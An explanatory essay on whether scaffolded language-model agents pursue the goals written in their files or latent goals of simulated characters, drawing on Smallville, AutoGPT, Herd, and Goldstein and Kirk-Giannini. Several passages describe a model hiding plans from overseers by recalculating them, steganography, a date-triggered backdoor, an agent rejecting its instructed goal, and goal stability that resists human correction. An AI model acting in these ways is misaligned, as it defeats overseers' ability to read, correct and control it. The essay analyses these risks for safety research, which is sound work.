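# Are the goals of scaffolded language-model agents legible? Written goals versus the latent goals of simulacra

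## What are scaffolded agents and simulacra?

A scaffolded agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and saves the results as text, so that what the model writes affects what it writes later. The saved text usually includes a statement of what the agent is meant to achieve. Researchers disagree about whether that statement is the agent's goal or only one input to a system whose real tendencies are found elsewhere. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone can read a text file, while interpreting the inside of a neural network remains difficult and unreliable.

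### The model and the scaffold

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Given "The pharmacist opened the", a model might put a high probability on "shop", a lower one on "letter" and almost none on "sonata". A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce sentences and pages. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model at the level of whole replies, as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs. A predictor is a language model considered only as that function.

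The context is all the text the model receives in one call, including instructions, any stored notes the program pastes in, and the model's own output so far. Only the context and the weights, which are the numbers inside the network set by training, can affect the output. So anything that carries over from one of an agent's calls to the next must be text.

Developers first train the network to predict text, adjusting its weights so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so the start of a recipe leads to more of the recipe. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after that, such as training on human ratings of replies or on rewards for completing tasks, and it turns a base model into something like ChatGPT. According to Liu and colleagues,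 most agents run on a model post-trained to follow instructions and get the rest of their structure from prompts, though some developers train the model further for the agent's job.

The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and memory files around the model. The combination of model and scaffold has no settled name. Liu and colleagues use "language agent", while the LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Language model cognitive architecture* lists "language model agent" and "scaffold agent" as alternatives to its own title.

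### One cycle in Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) described a scaffold in enough detail for a reader to follow each model call. They put 25 characters in a small game town, Smallville, and ran them all on one model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT.

Each character begins as a paragraph. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, a music theory student, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. Code splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory in the memory stream, a list in which every entry has a sentence, the time it was created and the time it was last used.

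During the game, the server adds a one-sentence observation to the stream for each thing within the character's view, such as John seeing Eddy on a short walk. For each new entry, the scaffold makes a small model call to score the event from 1 (mundane, like brushing teeth) to 10 (momentous, like a break-up). Tidying a room scored 2, and asking a crush on a date scored 8. The published prompt includes the new sentence but no description of the character, so the score reflects how momentous the model rates the event for people in general.

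The stream soon outgrows the context, and code has to choose which entries the next call will read. It ranks them by

score = recency + importance + relevance

with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the entry last came up, so an entry that has lain untouched for a day keeps about 89 per cent of its value before rescaling. Importance is the score from 1 to 10. For relevance, the model turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), and code measures how closely that list points in the same direction as the list for the current situation. The top entries that fit go into the prompt.

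Entries ranked below the cutoff stay in the file but don't affect that call. For example, when Park and colleagues asked a character named Tom about a Valentine's Day party, the system retrieved his plan to discuss the local election there but not the entry in which he heard about the party. He replied that he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he knew what he had to discuss if there was one.

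The scaffold runs a reflection whenever the importance scores of recent entries add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a game day. One model call takes the latest 100 entries and returns three questions that could be answered from them. Code retrieves memories for each question, and another call takes those memories and returns general statements with the numbers of the entries that support them. One statement was that Klaus Mueller, a student, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The scaffold stores these statements in the stream like any other memory, so a character's memory stream gradually fills with self-descriptions that no person wrote.

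Planning looks the most like plain text prediction. Eddy's prompt gives his name, age and traits, a few sentences about the composition he wants to spend more hours on, and a summary of yesterday. It ends with a heading for today's plan and the first number of a list. The model completes the list with five to eight items, including work on the composition from 1 to 5 p.m. The scaffold stores the plan in the stream, and later calls split it into hours and then into 5- to 15-minute blocks. Without a stored plan, the same model had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

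The last step is action. At 4:56 pm John is home early, and his stream records that he saw Eddy walking. The scaffold sends the model the time, the observation, a summary of John's character and a summary of his memories of Eddy, including that Eddy likes to walk when he is thinking about music. The prompt asks whether John should react, and how. The model answers that John could ask Eddy about his composition, so the scaffold rewrites John's plan from that minute on, and another model call generates what he says. When a character has to move, the model picks a place from a list, and ordinary path-finding code moves the figure there. Eddy's stream records John's approach as an observation, and the cycle starts again for Eddy.

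Park and colleagues tested how much the stored text contributes. They interviewed the characters under several versions of the scaffold and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. On a rating scale borrowed from competitive games, the full scaffold scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, and the version with no access to the stream 21.21. The stored text therefore affects how convincing a character seems, but the rankings did not measure whether the characters pursue the aims in their files.

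### AutoGPT and its successors

AutoGPT, an open program also from 2023 and the best-known example in the LessWrong entry, has a simpler loop. The user types in a goal, and one call turns it into a list of subgoals. The next call takes a subgoal and returns an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to write. The scaffold carries out the action and saves the result as text. Another call checks whether the result completes the subgoal, and the program then tries again or moves on. Early versions often repeated themselves endlessly or strayed from the task. Even so, AutoGPT's assigned goal was written in one line, whereas John Lin's aims are spread across a backstory, a few dozen reflections and a daily plan.

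By 2026 much of the work that scaffolds did in 2023 had moved into the model. Developers now post-train models specifically for agent work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, describes targeted training for professional environments and improvements in operating a computer. Current models also write long reasoning before they act. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct results, and OpenAI provides no setting to switch Astra's reasoning off. Context windows are also much larger. Smallville's memory streams did not fit into one call, whereas Astra's limit is 1,050,000 tokens, according to its developer page, also titled OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Long jobs still exceed that limit, so agents still use persistent memory, usually files that the model manages. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, edit and delete text files that survive from one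 session to the next. The system automatically adds an instruction to check these files before doing anything else and to record progress, since the context might be lost at any moment. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds a log of every change, so that a developer can trace which session a memory came from.

These files are as readable as Smallville's, but their contents are chosen differently. Smallville's code recorded everything in view and used a fixed formula to choose what to retrieve. In the newer design, the model's output determines what enters and leaves the file. Training on agent tasks also gives the weights more opportunity to acquire tendencies that affect how the model does those tasks, whatever the files contain.

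### Simulators and simulacra

People who had spent a lot of time with base models developed a second vocabulary for the same systems. On the simulator view, a predictor relates to the characters in its output roughly as a law of physics relates to the things it governs. Gravity acts on both a falling stone and a goat climbing a hill, but only the goat has a goal. Similarly, the predictor applies one rule to every context, and the aims and opinions in the text belong to particular characters. A character's failure at a task therefore need not mean that the predictor lacks the ability.

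A simulacrum is any character or process that the predictor's output depicts. It need not be an agent (a weather report counts), several can share a scene, and one can disappear when the scene changes. Conditioning is the way a context makes some continuations more likely than others, and so determines which simulacra appear. Smallville shows why it can be useful to distinguish simulacra from the predictor. Tom tells a neighbour that he dislikes Sam Moore, and John says that he will vote for Moore. Since gpt-3.5-turbo produced both remarks, it makes little sense to ask whether the model supported Moore, but it is reasonable to ask whether Tom or John did.

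The comparison to gravity may fit a commercial agent less well than a base model. Unlike gravity, predictors can be post-trained, and developers who do this make some characters far more likely than others across almost all contexts.

Park and colleagues themselves call their agents simulacra, in the subtitle "Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior". In a footnote, they explain that phrases about agents going to places are shorthand, that the characters resemble animated Disney figures, and that their behaviour does not imply genuine agency. They also describe retrieval as a way to condition the model's output. The same program can be described as an agent with stored memories, plans and goals, or as a simulacrum that a predictor produces in response to text.

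### What counts as a goal

In this dispute, a goal is a state of a system that explains and predicts its choices across changed circumstances. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a chess program could satisfy it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) quotes a similar formal definition from MacDermott and colleagues: a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. The standard illustration, a mouse in a maze with cheese, shows why the circumstances must change. A mouse that always turns left will find cheese that happens to be on the left, so we can only tell whether it turns left to get the cheese by moving the cheese.

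Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a version of this test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, which had to steer through a text map to a goal square. They found no significant change in performance when they mirrored the maps, rotated them or swapped start and finish. "It heads for the goal square" therefore predicts the agent's behaviour well, but not completely. When the map held a key but no door, the agent reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs but picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, so the text may also have contributed to this behaviour.

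Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse in a maze might want this particular cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If the maze has no cheese, aimless wandering is as consistent with wanting cheese as any other behavior is. They conclude that such a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, there is no final answer to what an agent's one true goal is. But we can still test whether the agent's written goal predicts what it does in new situations better or worse than a rival description.

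A written goal is just a stored sentence. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at Smallville's cafe, started with an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. She then invited guests and decorated the room, so the sentence predicted much of what she did. But other characters kept proposing additions that did not suit her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she rarely said no. Park and colleagues suspected that training the model to follow instructions had made the characters too cooperative.

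On one view, an agent that rereads its written goal at every step and plans from it in plain language has that goal, so anyone who reads its files can know what goal it is pursuing. On the simulator view, the text only conditions a predictor, which has to infer what lies behind the text. On this view, the dispositions that drive the agent's actions lie in how the predictor continues the text, and the agent's files may not mention them.

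## Why might an agent's written goals be its real goals?

A scaffolded agent has a sentence in its files that names its goal. Earlier AI systems trained to pursue something usually had no such sentence. Developers wrote a formula for scoring a system's behaviour, training adjusted the weights to raise the score, and people then had to watch the system to find out what it had learned to pursue. In 2023 several writers concluded that scaffolded agents would be easier to understand and control than the systems safety researchers had been worrying about.

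### Natural language alignment

Seth Herd spent about two decades building computer models of human thought before he turned to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit with human ones. When AutoGPT appeared in 2023, he recognised executive function (directing one's own thinking towards a goal) and episodic memory (recalling particular past events) from his old field. A bare language model has little of either. AutoGPT supplied both through prompts and text files, so mental steps that are hidden in a human brain were recorded as text.

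In Herd's proposal, which he called natural language alignment, people write the agent's top-level goals in ordinary language and can include ethical goals alongside the task. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to him to weigh ethical goals against practical ones much as a well-informed person would. He also wanted the goals to include corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. He found writing this goal in English more promising than training a network on behaviour that merely correlates with corrigibility and hoping that what it learned would generalize as it became more capable.

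An agent of this kind also summarises its thinking in English, so code can use another model call to compare each plan with the written goals. The program can stop and ask a human to inspect any plan that might violate the goals, change them or take the agent out of human control. Herd did not want to leave that judgement entirely to the agent.

He also argued that most alignment proposals he knew of required training methods that developers weren't using, so somebody would have to persuade companies to pay for them. But people were going to build agents like AutoGPT anyway, because they are useful and cheap to experiment with, and keeping an agent on a practical goal takes most of the same work as keeping it on an ethical one. He therefore thought natural language alignment was the most realistic option available, though incomplete.

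Herd attributed the written goal to a character the model plays, not to the model itself. He borrowed a popular image of the language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. The mask does the talking and uses the tools, and the scaffold prompts the model, as often as necessary, to predict the words of a character with the user's goals. To do harm on purpose, the model would have to trick the whole system it is part of. Herd's case is therefore compatible with much of the simulator view. His case depends on the model having no aims of its own and staying in character, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how goal-directed current models were or future ones would be.

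Herd listed other weaknesses too. Nobody knows how much processing lies behind each string of text, and the text could come to differ deceptively from that processing. Training on human ratings might push models towards steganography (hiding information inside innocent-looking text). A capable agent would also write far more than any person could read, so overseers would need software to find the dangerous parts. The agent's interpretation of a written goal could change as it learned. Herd suggested adding goal stability to the list of goals, but then noticed that an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to stop its user from inspecting and changing them.

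Herd credited David Shapiro with originating the approach in a 2021 book, *Natural Language Cognitive Architecture*, which Herd had not yet read. Shapiro's proposed top-level goals were to reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding in the universe. Herd expected these to lead to a world with no humans and many prosperous AIs that do not suffer. Anyone could have read those goals in advance, so a goal can be legible without being good.

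### How a program can turn a sentence into a goal

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe, to explain why a stored sentence might count as a goal. In folk psychology, a desire is roughly a state that leads someone to make plans that would satisfy it, given their beliefs. A stored goal plays the same role in a scaffolded agent. The scaffold sends the goal and the stored observations to the model, prompts it for a plan, and carries the plan out.

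Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this job the sentence's functional role, and they hold that the agent's architecture enforces it. You can learn what an agent wants by finding and reading the sentence that has the role of a desire. Their example from Smallville is Sam Moore, who wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him. They add that their argument doesn't require Sam to have real desires, only to behave as though he does.

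An agent's written goals have an advantage over human self-reports because they help cause what the agent does, though they may be one cause among several. A diary entry about wanting to run for office only records a wish, which would survive if someone burned the diary. An agent's goal sentence helps produce its next plan, so editing the sentence gives the model a different instruction.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the argument against three standard problems in AI safety. One is reward misspecification, where the scoring formula rewards something other than what the developer wanted. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Popov and colleagues tried to get an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. With a language agent, a developer would write "Put the red Legos on top of the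 blue Legos", and the model's common sense would rule out flipping.

Goal misgeneralization happens when the reward is right but the system learns a different rule that earned the same reward in training. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the experimenters then offered it red diagonal lines and yellow gems, it tended to choose the gems. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that you can tell a language agent which one matters, and they predict that an agent told to open chests won't hoard keys.

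The last problem is uninterpretability. People cannot easily say why a large network produced a given output, because the individual numbers inside it do not correspond to individual things in the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond by distinguishing personal from subpersonal processes. We can explain someone's trip to the shop at the personal level, by saying that they wanted milk, without knowing anything about their neurons, which belong to the subpersonal level. Language agents likewise have readable goals and plans on top of a network that nobody can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this does little to explain the network, but they think it lets us avoid having to explain it.

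They consider an extreme case in which an agent runs a mining submarine on the seabed, out of contact with people, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might carry on mining, but they expect it would still be interpretable because it would write out its reasons for whatever it did. This assumes that the written reasons are the ones that led to the action, an assumption they also defend against early evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

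The paper's answer to misspecification and misgeneralization has a gap. A developer who writes a goal in English relies on the model to take the sentence in its ordinary sense and act on it. Other developers trained that model, partly on human ratings, and the paper gives examples of such training going wrong. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, also explained how to steal without getting caught. If a model has learned a rule like "help regardless of harm", a goal written in English may not remove it, and both training problems would then remain in the model that interprets the goal.

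### From ten per cent to a twentieth of one per cent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much safer language agents would make the world. They began with a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had split the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of propositions and given each a probability. Four of them apply once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini understand as an agent that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all four are:

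.4 × .65 × .4 × .95 ≈ .1

On Carlsmith's figures, the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AGI is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". They try two numerical readings of those words. In one, the first and third probabilities fall by 90 per cent and the second by half. In the other, the first and third fall by half and the second by a quarter.

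| Proposition | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that performs similarly but lacks this safeguard | .4 | .04 | .2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | .65 | .325 | .49 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | .4 | .04 | .2 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | .95 | .95 | .95 |
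| All four together | about .1 | about .0005 | about .019 |

The multiplication is right, but Carlsmith's figures are his own judgements, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stipulate the reductions "for concreteness". The reductions also include a guess about how widely developers will use language agents. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the overall effect at about a factor of ten, while their two examples give factors of about 200 and 5.

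A more serious difficulty is that the two largest reductions both assume that an agent pursues its written goal. The first probability falls because developers can state the goal in English, and the third falls because overseers can read the agent's goals and plans and shut it down. If the agent pursues some other goal, both reductions are doubtful. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that written goals are real goals, accept the larger reduction if they are, and return to Carlsmith's figures if they aren't. Your estimate is then .9 × .0005 + .1 × .1, or about 1 per cent. That is roughly twenty times the paper's lower figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that written goals aren't real goals. The lower figure therefore depends on near-certainty that an agent's written goals are its real ones, which is the point in dispute.

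### A task queue that stores the opposite

In an online discussion of the argument, a reader disputed the claim that architecture enforces the role of stored text. The reader's example was BabyAGI, another open agent program from 2023, which keeps its tasks in a queue. Suppose a programmer adds a function that turns every task into its opposite before storing it and turns it back on retrieval. The queue now contains "Do not write a poem about existential risk", and the agent writes the poem. Someone who read only the queue would think the agent planned the opposite of what it does. The reader agreed that stored English would usually mean what it appears to mean, but denied that it must for every agent.

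The two philosophers accepted the example and narrowed their claim. They replied that stored sentences don't need their normal English meanings, as long as an observer can recover a translation function from the agent's architecture. This function takes a stored sentence and returns what it means for that agent. In the altered BabyAGI, the function is negation. If *n* turns a task *T* into its opposite, the program stores *n*(*T*) and later computes *n*(*n*(*T*)), which is *T* again. An observer who has read the code can apply *n* to each entry and recover the real plan.

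The reply answers the example but weakens the claim about legibility, because reading the file is no longer enough. A reader also has to understand the program that uses it. This is easy with an ordinary scaffold, since a programmer can read a few hundred lines of code and find a function that negates the written goal.

But after the scaffold retrieves a stored sentence, it passes the task to the model, whose weights also affect the action. The negation could be put there instead, by training the model to do the opposite of any task that carries a certain date. Nothing in the files or the code would reveal that rule. A complete translation function therefore has to cover both the scaffold and the model. An observer can recover the scaffold's part by reading, but recovering the model's part requires testing how it responds to instructions or looking inside the network.

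Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reasonably answer that models learn from human writing, so a model probably interprets written goals in roughly their ordinary English sense. Another participant in the discussion suggested something similar. This is plausible, but it's an empirical claim about particular models and doesn't follow from the architecture. A different commenter doubted it because a model that approximately simulates humans may also simulate their unstated goals.

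### Could the model use the agent for its own ends?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, that develops goals of its own during training. Asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it produces a plan that secretly promotes those goals. They give three reasons to think this would be very difficult:

- Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. It therefore has no incentive to mislead and no idea which answers would steer the agent.
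- The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so the model cannot remember a long-term plan from one call to the next.
- The agent's memory files could hold such a plan, but then people could read it there.

In the discussion they asked the reader to imagine being GPT-4, answering prompts from hundreds of thousands of people every day and forgetting everything after each reply. Now and then a prompt asks how someone with certain beliefs and desires would act, or asks for importance scores for a list of sentences. To exploit the agent, the model would have to work out that these prompts come from an agent, plan how to manipulate it, and store the plan where a later call would find it but a human observer would not.

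A critic replied that the first of these tasks might be easy. Each copy of the model sees only one prompt, so other users don't distract it. That prompt may be long and contain a lot of text in the model's own style. It may also list the very solutions the model would have tried first and explain why each attempt failed. A capable model could guess from this that a loop is running copies of it and collecting the results.

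The critic's answer on storage was a stronger objection. The model doesn't need to store a plan if it would arrive at the same plan again. Suppose a certain context leads the model to plan *P*. If the model changes the context only in ways that would still lead to *P* on the next call, the agent can follow *P* from beginning to end without any file mentioning it, because each call works out the plan again from the same weights. The critic conceded that a model with fixed weights that was never trained as an agent could probably *store* information only where people can see it. That concession doesn't help the case for legibility much if the model doesn't need to store its plan.

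Recalculation also doesn't require scheming. For example, a model might have acquired a preference for one supplier of party decorations. Whenever the agent needs decorations, the model recommends that supplier and gives a plausible reason. A schemer would need the three abilities in the philosophers' challenge, but this model doesn't have to know about the agent, form a strategy or hide a message, because its preference is in the weights and affects every call.

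### The three reasons since 2025

The claim that nobody tells the model it is driving an agent was already doubtful in 2023. It fits Smallville's scoring calls, in which the model is given a sentence and asked for a number. But AutoGPT's prompt advised the model that if it wanted to recall past events, "thinking about similar events will help you remember", which treats the model as something with a past and a continuing task. For many current agents the claim is false. For example, the instructions that come with Anthropic's memory tool make clear to the model that it is doing a continuing job.

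Training methods have changed too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, part of the online post-training textbook The RLHF Book, describes reasoning models that receive large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with checkable answers, as well as training on human ratings. *Lecture 5*, from the same textbook, reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become viable only with models from about 2024 onwards. In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could still recommend leaving GPT-4's reasoning roughly as it was and giving agents better memory and tools. Developers improved the memory and tools, but they also trained the models much more, as one of the critics had predicted.

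Knowing about the agent does not give a model a reason to misuse it. Losing the first premise removes an obstacle to secret goals without showing that any exist. But it also removes the philosophers' explanation of why a model would have no incentive to mislead.

The claim about fixed weights has held up better. Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory and memory changes alignment* (2025) describes three ways to give an agent lasting memory: managing the text in its context, retrieving stored text, and fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. In the projects that Herd knew of at the time, people directed any fine-tuning. Commenters on the essay had examined ChatGPT's new memory feature and found that it either had a detail from an earlier conversation or lacked it entirely. They took this as a sign that the system retrieves text rather than retraining the model for each user.

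An agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, although developers change them between versions. Fixed weights protect only against goals that would form during the job. They also preserve any tendency left by earlier training, and recalculation needs that tendency to stay constant.

The claim that a stored plan would be visible is still true of memory kept as text. But visibility helps only if someone reads the text and recognises what matters in it, and both have become harder now that agents manage their own notes over long jobs. Herd also describes a change that someone reading the memory could easily overlook. Suppose an agent has the goal of being helpful and harmless to people, and after some reasoning it stores the belief that "people" includes certain animals or AIs. The written goal hasn't changed and the new belief doesn't look like a plan, but the agent will now apply its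 goal very differently. To know what the agent is pursuing, an overseer would have to check both the goal and every stored belief that affects its meaning.

### Herd's later view

Herd has moved some way from his 2023 position. His *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* (2025) treats the goal in the prompt as one influence among several, along with the human texts in the original training data, post-training, conclusions the agent reaches while reasoning, and new interpretations it forms as it learns. Herd notes that models do seem "to mostly do what they're prompted to do", and this gives him hope that the prompted goal will stay dominant. But he attributes this behavior to training, which has so far been fairly mild. On this account, a written goal influences the agent because post-training gave the model a tendency to follow instructions, which doesn't come from any file.

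Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025) considers what happens when an agent examines that tendency. He imagines a capable, well-behaved successor to Anthropic's Claude that is sorting product reviews. When it finishes a subgoal and asks why it was pursuing it, the answer is a larger subgoal, which in turn serves the user's request. If it asks why it is following the user's request, its files contain no answer. The user's goal differs from the subgoals only by a label, and the agent's actual top-level goal is implicit in its trained weights.

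The agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, which would be fine. It might also conclude that a script has been inserting someone else's goal into its thoughts, and reject that goal. It would then object to the scaffold's repeated reminders, which in 2023 were supposed to keep the model in character. Herd does not claim to know which conclusion is more likely. He found no experiment that tested the question directly. The closest, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, checked only whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from subgoals to higher-level goals.

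He had hoped that training was giving models goals close enough to the intended ones, but he now thinks it probably isn't. To judge this, he lists the goals that would explain a model's good behaviour so far and asks whether the intended goal is more likely than all the others combined. He calls this method "incredibly inexact", and the result depends heavily on which alternatives one finds plausible enough to list.

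His confidence in oversight has also fallen. In 2023 he expected scaffolding to be the main way of turning models into competent agents, which would have given programmers a natural place to add a review before each action. Developers have since relied more on training, and he thinks training methods for the same purpose are more error-prone. He still values checks on an agent's written reasoning, but expects them to delay dangerous conclusions rather than prevent them permanently. He writes that his hopes for aligning such systems "plummet" if their reasoning isn't at least fairly faithful.

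Zhang (2026) argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that the language models people use in the near future will be what we now call scaffolds. If so, more of an agent's structure would return to code that programmers can read, though that code would still call trained networks.

Herd has not given up on the approach. In an undated profile, he says people can probably align language-model agents, even ones more competent than humans, with little or no reinforcement learning for alignment. He now favours making instruction-following the agent's central goal, so that people can keep correcting it. In the same profile, he puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50 per cent.

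## What does the simulator view say lies behind a written goal?

Herd's later essays place part of an agent's goal in its weights, as a trained tendency to do what the prompt asks. The simulator view makes the broader claim that a written goal is evidence about where the text came from, and that the model's output depends on what sort of source would have produced text like that. "Find the cheapest supplier" could appear in a procurement manual, a novel about a corrupt clerk or a test of an AI system, and the text would continue differently in each.

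### Prediction as inference about a source

Suppose a model has to continue a review that begins "I really wanted to love this blender". The next words depend on facts the text hasn't given, such as whether the blender broke and how angry the reviewer is. A good predictor allows for each possibility according to how probable the text so far makes it:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | z, context) · p(z | context)

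Each *z* is a kind of author, character or situation that could have produced the context. The last term is the probability of that source given the context. The term before it is the probability of the next piece of text if that source produced the context. The Σ means we multiply the two for every *z* and add the results.

The equation holds for any probability distribution, so no experiment on a language model could refute it. The simulator view adds the claim that we can predict a model's output well using sources that people would recognise, such as "disappointed customer". That claim could be false, and it is only about what the model outputs. The network need not store a list of characters or carry out this sum, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation.

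### The frugal clerk and the brand-loyal clerk

An invented example shows what this means for a written goal. A company's purchasing agent has a prompt telling it to pick the cheapest adequate supplier. Two characters fit the prompt. The first, with probability 0.9, is a frugal clerk who picks the cheapest supplier 98 per cent of the time. The second, with probability 0.1, is a brand-loyal clerk who has the same instructions but tends to find the cheap supplier inadequate, and picks it only 30 per cent of the time. The probability that the agent picks the cheapest supplier is

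0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.91

Now the agent's memory gains an entry praising a well-known brand. The frugal clerk would write such an entry with probability 0.05 and the brand-loyal clerk with probability 0.6, so the entry is 12 times as likely to come from the brand-loyal clerk. The odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the frugal clerk, and they are now 9 to 12. That gives the frugal clerk a probability of about 0.43, and the sum becomes

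0.43 × 0.98 + 0.57 × 0.3 ≈ 0.59

The written goal is unchanged, and anyone can read the new entry, which looks harmless. But a reader can't see the factor of 12, because it depends on how this model responds to such entries. With a model that gave both clerks the same probability of writing the entry, the odds would stay at 9 to 1. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the factor belongs to the model's part of the translation function.

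The agent also records its purchases, and each record is more evidence about the clerk:

| What the context contains | Probability of the frugal clerk | Probability of picking the cheapest supplier next |
|---|---|---|
| The written goal | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The goal and the entry praising the brand | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Both, plus a record of buying from the cheapest supplier | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Both, plus a record of buying from a dearer supplier | 0.02 | 0.31 |

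Two runs of this agent could start with identical files and later behave very differently because of one random draw. Neither run would contain a statement that the agent had stopped caring about price.

Reminding the agent of its goal does little to show which kind of clerk it is, because employers give both kinds the same instructions. A reminder could still change how each clerk behaves. If it raised the brand-loyal clerk's rate from 30 to 60 per cent, the 0.59 in the table would rise to about 0.76. Herd relied on such reminders to keep the mask, the character that acts, focused on the user's goals. In the example, this works to the extent that the character takes instructions seriously, which the written goal leaves open.

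### Any character, with any goal

The terms "simulator" and "simulacra" come from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who also proposed a prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any objective with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Janus derived this from an older idea in AI safety, the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If such agents are possible, and a good enough predictor can predict them, then it can simulate them.

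A better predictor can write a more capable saint or swindler, or a more convincing fool, but its characters don't necessarily have better goals. It also doesn't have to help them succeed. Ambitious villains in fiction often make a mistake that ruins their plans, so an accurate continuation of a villain's scheme may include one.

The thesis is about what a predictor can simulate, not which character a given prompt will produce. On that question, janus remarks that a couple of pages of text leave most of the process that produced them undetermined, and that the predictor has to fill in details as they become relevant. John Lin's paragraph in Smallville states that he loves to help people, but not whether he would overcharge a customer he disliked. If the situation came up, the model would produce an answer that nobody could have found in the paragraph beforehand.

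### Authors that no label names

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether predictors infer their sources in this way. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. One author writes each article, and no article names its author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

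Articles by A-type authors are internally consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions. To predict the rest of an article, the network therefore had to infer the author's type from the opening. When Andreas sampled new articles from it, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. Andreas could also make the network produce A-type text 89 per cent of the time by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles.

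In this case, something like *z* was inside the network, and it affected the output without any text naming it. But Andreas had designed a world with exactly three kinds of author, and people who write on the internet don't fall into a fixed set of kinds. He also reports a result from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single neuron that predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

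Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text. He opens with a failure, in which a GPT-3 model wrote that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that their mother always made it for them as a child, which no coherent author would have meant. He also argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by people who disagree to have beliefs as a whole, because the beliefs exist only for the particular agents it is modelling. The same reasoning seems to apply to goals.

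### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. This lets us use ordinary words like "wants" and "believes" about the character without applying them to the network. They then revise the comparison, because a language model works more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a part than like an actor, who usually knows it in advance.

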